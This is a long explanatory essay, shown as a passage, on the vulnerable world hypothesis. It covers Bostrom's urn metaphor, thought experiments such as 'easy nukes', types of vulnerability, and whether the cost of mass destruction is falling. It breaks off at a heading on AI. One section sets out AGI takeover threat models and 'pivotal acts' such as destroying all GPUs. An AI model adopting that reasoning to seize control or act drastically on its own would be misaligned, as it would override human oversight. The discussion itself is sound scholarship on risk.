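# The vulnerable world hypothesis and the falling threshold for destroying the world

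## The idea that cheap destructive technology endangers everyone

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger than they are now. The underlying worry is that an invention could put enormous destructive power within reach of so many people that somebody would almost certainly use it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, named the hypothesis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He was writing about technology in general, and others have since applied his reasoning to nanotechnology, geoengineering and, most often, artificial intelligence.

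Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention, and it can't be put back once drawn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray, meaning moderately harmful or both good and bad. On balance they have helped people. The human population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and in the last two centuries incomes and life expectancy have also risen. Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since he sees no sign that humanity has been especially careful or wise about what it invents.

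Bostrom admits that his metaphor of drawing inventions like balls from an urn is crude. In its simplest version, the color of every ball is a complete surprise, but researchers often have some idea where their work may lead, so he suggests giving the balls textures that hint at their colors. He also ties some balls together with string, because one discovery leads to others. And he replaces the single careful hand with a crowd of prospectors competing for gold and glory. If texture is a clue, people can leave the worst-feeling balls alone for a while, but in a crowd, someone else may draw any ball that one person leaves.

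### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

Bostrom shows what a black ball might look like by changing one fact in the history of the atomic bomb. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of a speech in which Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Later work showed that nobody can build a bomb without several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and that making either one takes a great deal of money and effort. In Bostrom's hypothetical scenario, which he calls "easy nukes", a person could instead set off a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

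Szilard sees at once that he must keep the discovery secret, but few physicists will stop publishing unless he tells them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Physics also keeps advancing, and before long any inventive science student could make the same discovery. So Szilard goes to Albert Einstein, as he did in reality, and the two write to President Roosevelt. In reality the American government responded with the Manhattan Project, its wartime program to build the bomb. In the altered history it tries to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories, without being able to say publicly why.

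In Bostrom's scenario, the ban closes university physics departments and forces out staff and students, who wonder what the secret could be. Some of them guess it. A few of those tell colleagues to impress them, and someone who thinks the ban is foolish publishes the secret on principle. Bostrom cites a real precedent for such publication. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* decided to publish secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy, and its writer argued that secrecy let the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. Even if every American kept quiet, spies would carry the secret abroad or foreign scientists would discover it themselves.

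The remaining option is to restrict the materials. Nobody would agree to give up glass, metal or electricity because of a rumor, but the political will might appear after nuclear explosions in a few cities. Metal is too basic to civilization to ban. A government could outlaw glassmaking and confiscate window panes, but shards would remain scattered around for years, and some people would hide their batteries before the police came for them. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grudge and people who want to see what happens would go on destroying cities.

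Bostrom describes two possible outcomes. In the optimistic one, people abandon the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance, with paid informants, police raids on private homes and execution on the spot for anyone who owns forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can build a bomb. Even then, survivors would remember the method or their descendants would rediscover it, and people could use it again as soon as somebody relearned how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

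A thought experiment of this kind cannot show how likely a black ball is, and Bostrom does not claim that it can. He regards the truth of his hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. The thought experiment does isolate the part that physics played in the actual outcome. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group or private person has ever had one. Treaties and efforts against proliferation deserve some of the credit, but they could work by controlling a rare material that takes a large industrial effort to make. Without that obstacle, it is hard to see what the same diplomats and police could have done.

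When a destructive technology becomes cheap enough for many people to own, everyone's safety generally depends on its worst or most careless owner rather than its average one. Most familiar dangers are different. Road deaths, for example, depend largely on how ordinary drivers drive, because even a very bad driver can kill only so many people. If every car could destroy a city, careful driving by most people would offer little protection.

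### The idea before Bostrom

The idea that one person could wield atomic energy is older than the bomb. A character in H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) imagines a power source so potent that a man could carry in his hand enough energy to light a city for a year or fight a fleet of battleships. After Hiroshima the idea moved quickly into politics. The philosopher Bertrand Russell was among the first to take it up, in *The Atomic Bomb* (1945), an article calling for new political thinking that appeared in a Glasgow newspaper twelve days after the attack. In mid-November the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada conceded that there could be no adequate military defence against the new weapons, in a statement printed in the British parliamentary record (Hansard, 1945).

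Two weeks later, on 28 November, Russell spoke about the bomb in the House of Lords, where he had inherited a seat. According to *Russell in the Lords*, he spoke there only six times in four decades, when questions of peace and war moved him to. Hansard (1945) records him saying that the bomb was in its infancy and would soon become "both much more destructive and very much cheaper to produce". He said it would not be very difficult to spray a countryside with radioactive material that killed every living thing in it, even the insects. He also said that a bomb like the existing one might ignite a far more violent explosion by fusing hydrogen into heavier elements, which is roughly how the hydrogen bomb came to work. He then asked whether a scientific society can continue to exist or must destroy itself.

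Russell argued that war had to be abolished, because making it rare would not be enough. He had no faith in what he called paper prohibitions, because nobody could enforce them and a country that expected war would lose more by obeying one than by breaking it. He wanted an international body that was strong enough to fight a great power and was the only holder of atomic weapons. Without such a body, he foresaw a few survivors in outlying districts who were too unscientific to make bombs. This outcome is very close to Bostrom's second ending.

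Other peers in the debate raised points that Russell did not. The speaker before him said the bomb would, for the first time, let small countries match the offensive strength of a great power. Viscount Maugham, a lawyer who spoke after Russell, doubted that any measure could protect people from all possible future inventions, since they could deal only with the secrets they knew about. He proposed that trustees hold the bomb for humanity, and he was content for the United States to do so forever if the United Nations would not. He also took comfort in the fact that "you cannot make a bomb by mistake."

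Russell's prediction that bombs would become more destructive soon came true. In 1954 an American test released about a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. His prediction that they would become cheap was much less accurate, at least if cheap means that someone other than a government could afford one. But his argument did not need bombs to be that cheap, because it concerned states at war, whereas in "easy nukes" private individuals destroy the world. Despite this difference, the EA Forum's *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, an encyclopedia entry on a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, counts the speech as an early version of Bostrom's idea. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, whom the entry cites, people who worried about the future of the species focused on nuclear war because nuclear weapons were the only known technology in 1945 that could threaten humanity's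 existence.

As other potentially destructive technologies appeared, people began to worry about what small groups and individuals might do with them, as well as governments. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about self-replicating technologies, and AI researchers began joking that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by a point every eighteen months. In *Handling destructive technology* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano came close to the general form of Bostrom's hypothesis. He argued that solving the problem of controlling AI would only delay the need for global coordination, though he thought it well worth doing. A world that cannot restrain its members may survive one dangerous invention and still have to face the next.

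Bostrom's paper was circulating by November 2018 and appeared in *Global Policy* a year later. It turned a recurring fear into a hypothesis with a formal definition and a classification of the ways it could come true. The fear is now common in arguments about AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, found ten speakers who argued that technology outruns human wisdom, that powerful tools reach people who lack the motives or the competence to use them safely, and that accidents and abuse follow. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (January 2026) quoted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who warned that disturbed and unskilled people could gain the most from AI that made mass killing easier and who was most worried about biology.

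### AGI, alignment and pivotal acts

Amodei warns that AI could help people who want to kill. In a different argument, the AI itself is the black ball. This argument involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, calls an AI system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Those values need not be good. An AGI that perfectly obeyed a dictator would be aligned with the dictator, and the essay *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that for this reason many people may come to fear aligned AGI almost as much as unaligned AGI.

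Unaligned AGI need not involve any hatred of people. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* gives the usual reasoning that humans are potential threats and use up resources, so a system with almost any goal that leaves out human welfare would have reason to kill them if it found an easy and reliable way. The makers of such a system might have wanted only a good product. On this view, someone can build the deadly version by mistake, so Maugham's comfort doesn't apply, and the people to worry about include everyone who is merely careless.

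The third term, *pivotal act*, means a single large action, usually carried out with aligned AI, that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the idea with a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. Cards are dealt until an ace turns up, and the harmless cards dealt before it make no difference. A pivotal act either changes the deck, for instance by making most of the remaining aces red, or stops the deal. Curing cancer would be wonderful, but it would do neither. Bostrom's urn metaphor has no equivalent of a pivotal act. His remedy is stronger institutions, and Arbital rates even a unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline pivotal act.

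The best-known example of a pivotal act, from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), is to burn all GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AGI, uses the example to indicate roughly how powerful the act would have to be, and does not recommend it. His standard for alignment is modest, since he would accept an AGI that could carry out a task of that size with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people.

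His AGI proliferation argument is that as chips spread and methods improve, weaker and weaker actors will become able to build AGI. Eventually one of them will build an unaligned AGI, and a single one is enough to destroy the world. He concludes that whoever first has aligned AGI must use it to stop anyone from building unaligned AGI.

The last step holds only if there is no other way to stop the spread. Yudkowsky allows for one exception, a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, now asks governments to prepare for something like it. Its *Summary* (2026) calls for an "off switch": the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects and verify that none continue elsewhere.

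Critics also raise a broader parity objection. Other powerful technologies, from industrial machinery to genetic engineering, have also spread to weaker and less careful people, yet hardly anyone thinks their inventors should have used them to stop everyone else. Unless defenders of the argument can show what makes AGI different, it implies that those inventors should have done so.

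## The vulnerable world hypothesis and its four types of vulnerability

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that the urn contains at least one black ball. The urn metaphor doesn't define a black ball precisely enough to settle whether AGI or any other invention is one. Bostrom also gives a stricter version of the hypothesis. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization has sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition, his name for the present world order.

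### The parts of the definition

Bostrom uses "technology" in its broadest sense, to include scientific ideas, ways of organizing people and even ideologies. Technological development would therefore stop only if people almost everywhere stopped inventing things. He considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe. So the condition that development continues will nearly always hold in practice.

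The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that this condition is ambiguous. He argues that Bostrom treats invention as essentially random and then asks how to police the results, when people could map the possible technologies in advance and leave the black balls in the urn. He compares this to repairing a car, which looks hopeless to a driver who knows nothing about engines but not to a good mechanic, who has a mental map of what each part does and which ones tend to fail. He is right that the wording is ambiguous, but a map of dangerous technologies would protect the world only if every inventor respected it, and a world that could enforce this would already have partly left the semi-anarchic default condition.

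Three features define that condition. First, preventive policing is limited. No state can watch people closely enough and step in quickly enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the group's actions. Second, global governance is limited and cannot reliably make countries cooperate when their vital security is at stake. Third, motives vary widely. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so harmed them badly.

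Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for a world with no authority above its states. Bostrom's term also covers states' limited control over the people within them. Even well-run states cannot prevent all murders, but they can tolerate this because a murderer rarely kills many people.

Bostrom calls the few people who would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves the apocalyptic residual. He argues that human character and circumstances are so diverse that, for almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating, some small fraction of people would choose it. Some might act out of ideological hatred and others because of delusions. Threats of punishment wouldn't deter them, since they would go ahead even if they were certain to get caught. They are dangerous only if they are also empowered actors, meaning people with enough skill, money, material and help to do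 the damage.

Ćirković compares the residual to the richest 1 per cent, whose membership changes every year, and asks what puts somebody into it. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the residual's members. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence for how many people radicalize and why, though Ćirković also cites scholars who noted a morbid streak in totalitarian ideologies.

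The size of the residual also depends on the act. Hackers have already shut down a city's vital services for ransom, and Bostrom thinks that far fewer people would threaten a city with a nuclear bomb. But he expects that the idea would occur to many more people once someone had destroyed a city this way.

Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today. As a share of the population, it is more than twice the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. The economic threshold is also far more severe than the Great Depression, which probably cut world GDP by no more than 15 per cent, and the world economy regained most of that loss within a few years.

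Bostrom is best known for his work on human extinction, but he set the threshold of harm well below it because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Even without a threat of extinction, people who distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions, and someone who values national sovereignty might still prefer a world government to a nuclear holocaust.

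He also defines a stronger version, the existential-risk vulnerable world hypothesis (x-VWH), in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe, meaning the extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or permanent damage to its future potential. If x-VWH is true, the ordinary version is true as well. But the ordinary version could be true without x-VWH, because a war that killed a fifth of humanity would count as civilizational devastation even if the survivors later recovered completely.

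Other writers use different thresholds. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) takes the hypothesis to mean that some cheap and easily made technology could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Evidence for Bostrom's version may therefore give little support to Nielsen's, and two people who disagree about "the hypothesis" may be discussing different claims.

Bostrom does not claim that civilization is doomed. The "unless" clause in his definition allows for what he calls stabilization, which means changing the semi-anarchic default condition enough that a vulnerability does not end in catastrophe. A vulnerable world that stabilized in time could survive indefinitely. Bostrom argues that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

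### Type-1: easy nukes

Bostrom sorts vulnerabilities into four types by who does the damage and why. A Type-1 vulnerability exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic default condition, the apocalyptic residual is extremely likely to devastate civilization.

His example is the "easy nukes" scenario. Even there, one person probably could not devastate civilization, because building hundreds of bombs and carrying them to hundreds of cities without getting caught would be very hard. But hundreds of people, acting alone and for their own reasons, could each destroy one city.

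How easy a technology must be to use before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage each use does. Bostrom illustrates this with two scenarios in which five semi-skilled people work for a year. In "moderately easy nukes", they produce one bulky bomb with a yield of a few kilotons. Terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, so this might not be a civilizational vulnerability. In "moderately easy bio-doom", they produce a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom thinks this would probably destroy civilization within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

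If each small bomb killed 50,000 people, killing 15 per cent of humanity would take roughly 24,000 bombs and as many team-years of work, whereas the pathogen would take one team-year. The economic standard might be met with far fewer bombs, since world trade could hardly carry on as usual after the loss of a few hundred cities, but the gap would still be enormous. A technology can therefore put civilization at risk while it is still far beyond the reach of ordinary people.

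### Type-2: safe first strike and worse global warming

Mass destruction could also become more likely, even without becoming easier, if people had stronger reasons to cause it. Bostrom calls this a Type-2 vulnerability and divides it into two subtypes.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example, "safe first strike", is an altered Cold War. In the real one, both the United States and the Soviet Union had a reasonably secure second-strike capability by the mid-1960s. Each could still retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither could expect to gain by striking first. Missile submarines were especially useful for retaliation, because most strategists believed that no attacker could find and sink them all at once.

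Bostrom changes a few technical facts without making nuclear bombs cheaper or more common. Suppose that submarines had been easy to track, that one nuclear explosion could destroy other nuclear weapons over a much larger area, and that nobody could detect a missile launch in time to respond. The side that struck first would have survived fairly well, or might at least have believed it would, and the other would have lost everything. In a crisis, each government would have had to worry that the other was about to decide to strike first, and that fear alone could have started a war.

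This altered world may be closer to the real one than it looks. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled that American forces could once identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. He also notes that better sensors, drones and data processing now threaten the deterrents of states with small nuclear arsenals.

In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many people each have an incentive to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect devastates civilization. Bostrom's example is "worse global warming", in which the climate is several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than it is in reality, so that the world faces warming of 15 or 20 degrees instead of about 3. He admits that this is a rather remote possibility, because carbon dioxide levels were about ten times higher in the Cambrian period, and complex life could probably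 not have developed on a planet with such a sensitive climate. A more realistic example would be an artificial gas. Chlorofluorocarbons, which damaged the ozone layer, are also powerful greenhouse gases, and industry might have found far more uses for them before anyone noticed a delayed effect on the climate.

The incentive could be very small. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person a fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world's population does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might tempt that many people, partly because most people give so little to global charity.

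If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would do it, a handful of nuclear powers would be little cause for alarm. The same proportion would be disastrous in a world of easy nukes, where billions of people would have the means. A Type-2 vulnerability doesn't depend on such rare actors, because its incentives appeal to ordinary people and governments.

### Type-0: surprising strangelets

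Civilization might also destroy itself by accident. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, realized that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything in the Earth's history and might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or the sea. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered further calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. The first nuclear test, in 1945, confirmed this. In a 1946 report, written after the United States had exploded at least three atomic bombs, Teller and two colleagues called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. They still considered further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

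A later calculation did go wrong. Before Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the reaction. Lithium-7 contributed even more, and the yield was 15 megatons. The blast destroyed much of the test equipment, and the fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that the scientists made their mistake about this bomb and not about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. He uses the name "Castle Bravissimo" for a hypothetical world in which an explosion could ignite it, the physicists overlooked the danger as easily as they overlooked lithium-7, and all life on Earth ended in 1945.

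Bostrom changes the example to show that such a disaster might not be a pure accident. Suppose careful work had put the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 1 per cent, and certainty would have taken another ten years. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted humanity to wait, but they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler might not stop for a 1 per cent risk. They might have gone ahead with the test to prevent a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons. If the atmosphere had then caught fire, nobody would have intended it, but a race between enemies would have caused it. Bostrom therefore counts this version as Type-2a, like the safe first strike, although here the actors risk devastation rather than launch a deliberate attack. He puts a race to build superintelligent machines in the same category.

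Their fear of Hitler could have been mistaken. Bostrom cites an account by Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, suggesting that the physicist Werner Heisenberg discussed a runaway chain reaction with Hitler, and that the possibility may have made Hitler less keen on the bomb. The Americans had no way of knowing this, and so a race can push people into a terrible risk even if their rival would have been willing to stop.

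Bostrom reserves Type-0 for devastation that comes from bad luck. The technology must carry a hidden risk, and the people in charge must be ready to use it even if they are all cooperating, because they wrongly believe it will do more good than harm. His cleaner example is "surprising strangelets", in which a particle physics experiment starts a reaction that turns ordinary matter into an exotic form called strange matter and destroys the planet. Physicists have analyzed this risk and found it negligible. Bostrom thinks a hidden flaw in their analysis is much more likely than such extreme bad luck. He concedes that even this example involves some competition, since countries fund particle accelerators partly for prestige.

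Bostrom adds in a note that Type-0 can be seen as the limiting case of Type-1, in which the number of ill-intentioned people needed for devastation falls to zero. Easy nukes might require several hundred such people, and an easily made pathogen might require one. In the strange matter experiment, responsible scientists could cause the disaster after checking their work about as carefully as scientists usually do, so screening out malicious people wouldn't prevent it.

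### How vulnerabilities open and close

A vulnerability has a beginning and sometimes an end. In the easy nukes scenario, it begins when somebody discovers the easy method. It ends if a later technology makes it affordable to prevent nuclear explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if civilization loses the ability to produce them. Losing the ability to make bombs might not be enough, because old bombs could outlast the factories. If no defense is possible and civilization never loses the technology, the world is permanently vulnerable. Stabilization uses new policing or governance to keep anyone from devastating civilization with the method, but the vulnerability remains because the method still works.

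A vulnerability can also develop gradually. A new technology might at first require special equipment and years of training, so that only the staff of certain laboratories could misuse it. Bostrom thinks this stage could last several years, during which screening those staff more closely would meaningfully reduce the risk of misuse.

The order of inventions also matters. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) uses the term "recipe for ruin" for a simple, inexpensive procedure that an individual or small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. This is close to a Type-1 vulnerability and excludes arms races and global warming. Nielsen once assumed that the laws of physics and the existing level of technology determined whether such recipes existed, but he now thinks they also depend on the surroundings.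 For example, a pathogen may devastate one population but have no effect on another that is already immune. Similarly, long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective missile shield is invented first.

He allows for exceptions, which he calls dominant recipes for ruin. These are extremely difficult to defend against in any surroundings. An example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He finds that recipe implausible, but if it existed, the only protection would probably be to suppress the research that led to it.

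### The Friendly World Hypothesis and a planet of magnesium sand

Most people who support open scientific research assume, often without saying so, that there is no recipe for ruin to be found. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls this assumption the Friendly World Hypothesis. He defines it roughly as the claim that, even if people remain in the semi-anarchic default condition, they are extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable. He says he believed this for most of his life and now doubts it.

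Nielsen considered defining the Friendly World Hypothesis as the denial of Bostrom's hypothesis, but decided against it. Bostrom's hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely, so it would be false if the worst technology ever discovered gave civilization an even chance of devastation, yet nobody would call such a world friendly. Nielsen prefers to describe a position that people might want to defend and to treat everything between it and Bostrom's as a continuum. His wording allows both hypotheses to be true at once. If the worst possible invention killed a fifth of humanity but civilization carried on, the world would be vulnerable by Bostrom's standard and friendly by Nielsen's.

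Nielsen shows how a recipe for ruin could go unsuspected by imagining a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Magnesium is very reactive, but each grain has a thin coat of magnesium oxide, left over from a time when the air contained some oxygen. The inhabitants have never seen a fire, because carbon dioxide puts out ordinary ones. But if somebody produced a little oxygen and an intense spark, the sand would catch fire. Magnesium burns so hot that it can break down carbon dioxide and use the oxygen in it, so the fire could spread wherever there was sand.

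An advanced civilization could live on this planet for a long time with good reason to feel safe. A fire that consumed everything would seem absurd until its scientists understood a good deal of chemistry, and after that almost anyone could start one. The example does not show that Earth is such a planet, and Nielsen has checked only the basic chemistry without doing the detailed calculations. It would be useful even if those calculations ruled it out, because it shows that a long record of safety may reflect only ignorance.

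Earth's survival so far is good evidence against disasters that a lightning strike could cause, but much weaker evidence against disasters that take deliberate design. People often argue that if a catastrophe were truly easy to set off, one would already have happened by chance, and nobody would be here to discuss it. They have used this argument to rule out ice-nine, a fictional form of water that freezes every ocean it touches. Nielsen replies that water molecules can be arranged in far too many ways for more than a tiny fraction to have occurred naturally in billions of years, while a person who understands water doesn't have to search at random.

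Experts can also be wrong about what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off and said that he spoke as an expert in explosives. He had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy. His knowledge of explosives was little help because the bomb worked on a different principle.

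### Whether anyone could test the hypothesis

An obvious objection is that no observation could refute Bostrom's hypothesis. It has no deadline, so a thousand safe years would not refute it. It also covers every technology people might ever invent, and nobody can examine them all. If civilization survived a terrible invention, a defender could say that civilization must have sufficiently left the semi-anarchic default condition. As Nielsen points out, even a catastrophe would not settle the matter. It would refute the friendly view but would not show that the disaster had been nearly inevitable. Bostrom's claim that humanity has survived so far by luck has a similar problem because, as Ćirković remarks, luck is notoriously hard to prove.

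Such a loose claim could do harm if people used it to justify drastic policies. The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Bostrom on his blog in 2018, cited the legal saying that bad cases make bad law and warned against planning around very unlikely scenarios with extreme outcomes. In other extreme scenarios, more government causes the disaster, and he doubts that anyone can weigh the two kinds of scenario against each other.

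Bostrom defends the hypothesis as useful for bringing important possibilities to light, whether or not it is true. Nielsen adds that people can find it more or less plausible as they learn about the world, even if they cannot test it. Fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics were all hard to foresee before people encountered or understood them, and he thinks this should make everyone cautious. These examples are fair evidence that nature holds powerful surprises, but weaker evidence that any of them will be cheap, because nuclear weapons were a complete surprise and have stayed expensive.

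The best reply, from Nielsen (2026) in *Which Future?*, is to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time, with its existing technology and institutions, rather than whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity with extinction. By 1960 they plausibly could, though maintaining the threat took a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. Nielsen argues that in 2026, bioengineering plausibly lets smaller actors cause world-changing destruction at much lower cost.

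People can investigate claims like these by asking how many people could use a particular technology, what it would cost, how long the preparations would take, whether anyone would notice them and what defenses exist. Before anyone had built an atomic bomb, Teller's colleagues studied whether one would ignite the atmosphere. Such studies can miss something important, as Castle Bravo showed, but they provide a kind of evidence that nobody could collect about the whole urn.

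Treating vulnerability as a matter of degree also changes which precautions the danger can justify. A technology with a 5 per cent chance of devastating civilization would fall far short of Bostrom's definition, but most people would accept considerable expense and inconvenience to avoid that risk. Far fewer would accept constant surveillance, and those who did would want good evidence for the 5 per cent estimate.

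## Whether the skill and money needed for mass destruction are falling

"Moore's Law of Mad Science" is the joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. It parodies Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. *Is Moore's Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* attributes the joke to Yudkowsky, as many people do.

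The vulnerable world hypothesis concerns only whether a dangerous level of technology lies ahead, while the joke adds that destroying the world is getting easier over time. A forum post titled *open problems in the law of mad science* explains the difference with nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would happen if they cost a dollar and fitted in a pocket, whereas believers in the law think their price and size are already falling. The post also calls the law vague, because the pace is unlikely to have been the same in the eleventh century as in the twentieth and nobody has worked out what sets it. The post suggests that economic growth might, in which case lifting people out of poverty could also make the world easier to destroy.

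The vulnerable world hypothesis and the claim that the threshold is falling could each be true without the other. The threshold is the least skill, money, material, time and help an actor would need to cause civilizational devastation. A black ball could arrive without warning after centuries in which mass destruction got no easier. Or the threshold could fall for decades and then settle at a level that only governments can reach. But a falling threshold is easier to find evidence for, because people can measure a trend before a disaster happens.

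Even a slow trend could have large effects. Psychologists scale IQ scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Suppose the world's 8.2 billion people fit this curve, destroying the world now takes an IQ of 160, and that minimum falls by one point every eighteen months. About 260,000 people would be above the minimum today. After 22.5 years the minimum would be 145, with 11 million people above it. After 45 years it would be 130, with 187 million above it, about 700 times as many as today. Each one-point drop would add more people than the one before, from about 84,000 for the first to about 28 million for the last.

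These figures depend heavily on the starting point, which is arbitrary. If the minimum IQ were already 130, the same 45 years would bring it down to 100 and multiply the number of people who meet it by only 22. Also, no one knows whether the bell curve holds at 160, where tests are unreliable.

### Separate barriers instead of IQ

A bigger problem is that lack of intelligence isn't what stops most people from destroying the world. Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction but could not have built a bomb by himself, and Aum Shinrikyo failed to make an effective biological weapon even though its members included trained scientists. The threshold is better divided into separate barriers: knowledge of what to do, hands-on skill, materials, money, helpers and time.

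Money, skill and helpers can partly replace one another. Money can hire skilled people, and a patient person can learn a skill instead of paying for it. Unlike money or skill, helpers also put the plotter at risk, since any of them might go to the police. A tool that let one person do the work of five would save wages and remove four possible informants.

An actor has to get past every barrier, so removing one may greatly increase the number of people capable of an attack or barely change it. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a thousand has the knowledge for some attack, one in a hundred has the skill and one in a million can get the material. If these were independent, the expected number of people worldwide with all three would be about 0.08. Giving everybody the knowledge would raise it to about 80. In practice they are unlikely to be independent. If the only people who can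 get the material are specialists who already know what to do with it, spreading the knowledge would add hardly anyone.

### The nuclear barrier that held

Nuclear weapons are close to that second case. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, according to Nielsen, but bombs later became much cheaper for governments that already knew how to make them. He cites an estimate by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, that one model with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons cost $4.9 million per bomb in 1996 dollars, including development and testing. He calculates that this is about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars. Electricity with the same energy as a kiloton would cost around $50,000 at wholesale prices.

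The low figure is what a bomb cost a state that already had the reactors, factories and laboratories. A newcomer would have to build them or steal what they produce. Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, worried that anyone who had the plutonium could make a crude bomb fairly easily. But plutonium is still hard to make, and Nielsen points out that states control its distribution under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

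If Moore's Law of Mad Science applied to nuclear weapons, the IQ needed to build one would have dropped by one point every 18 months, or 54 points since 1945. The relevant physics has become much easier to learn, and computers are far more powerful. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, because enriched uranium and plutonium are still hard to produce.

The barrier may not last. A cheap and compact way to enrich uranium would weaken the control that has mattered most, and Bostrom advises scientists not to work on laser isotope separation, which enriches uranium with lasers. But the barrier has held for eight decades, and anyone who expects every destructive technology to become cheap needs to explain why nuclear weapons have not.

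### Cheaper DNA

Biology has no material as hard to make as plutonium. Organisms reproduce, so a small sample can become a large one, and thousands of universities, hospitals and companies have the equipment to work with them. Manufacturers also sell DNA to order. They charged several dollars for each letter of a custom-made gene around 2000 and about ten cents by the late 2010s.

The price of synthetic DNA is the clearest example of a falling cost, but DNA is only one ingredient. The buyer still needs a laboratory, other supplies and the skill to turn the DNA into a virus. Many manufacturers also check orders for dangerous sequences, though not all do. A hundredfold drop in the price of DNA might reduce a project's total cost by very little if most of the money goes on wages and failed attempts.

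Most of the recent debate is therefore about knowledge and skill, and whether AI supplies them. Harvard's Belfer Center considers this the most immediate risk of misuse of AI in biology. It expects large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to help people search the literature, reason through procedures and find out what went wrong, which once took long experience.

### What AI adds to knowledge

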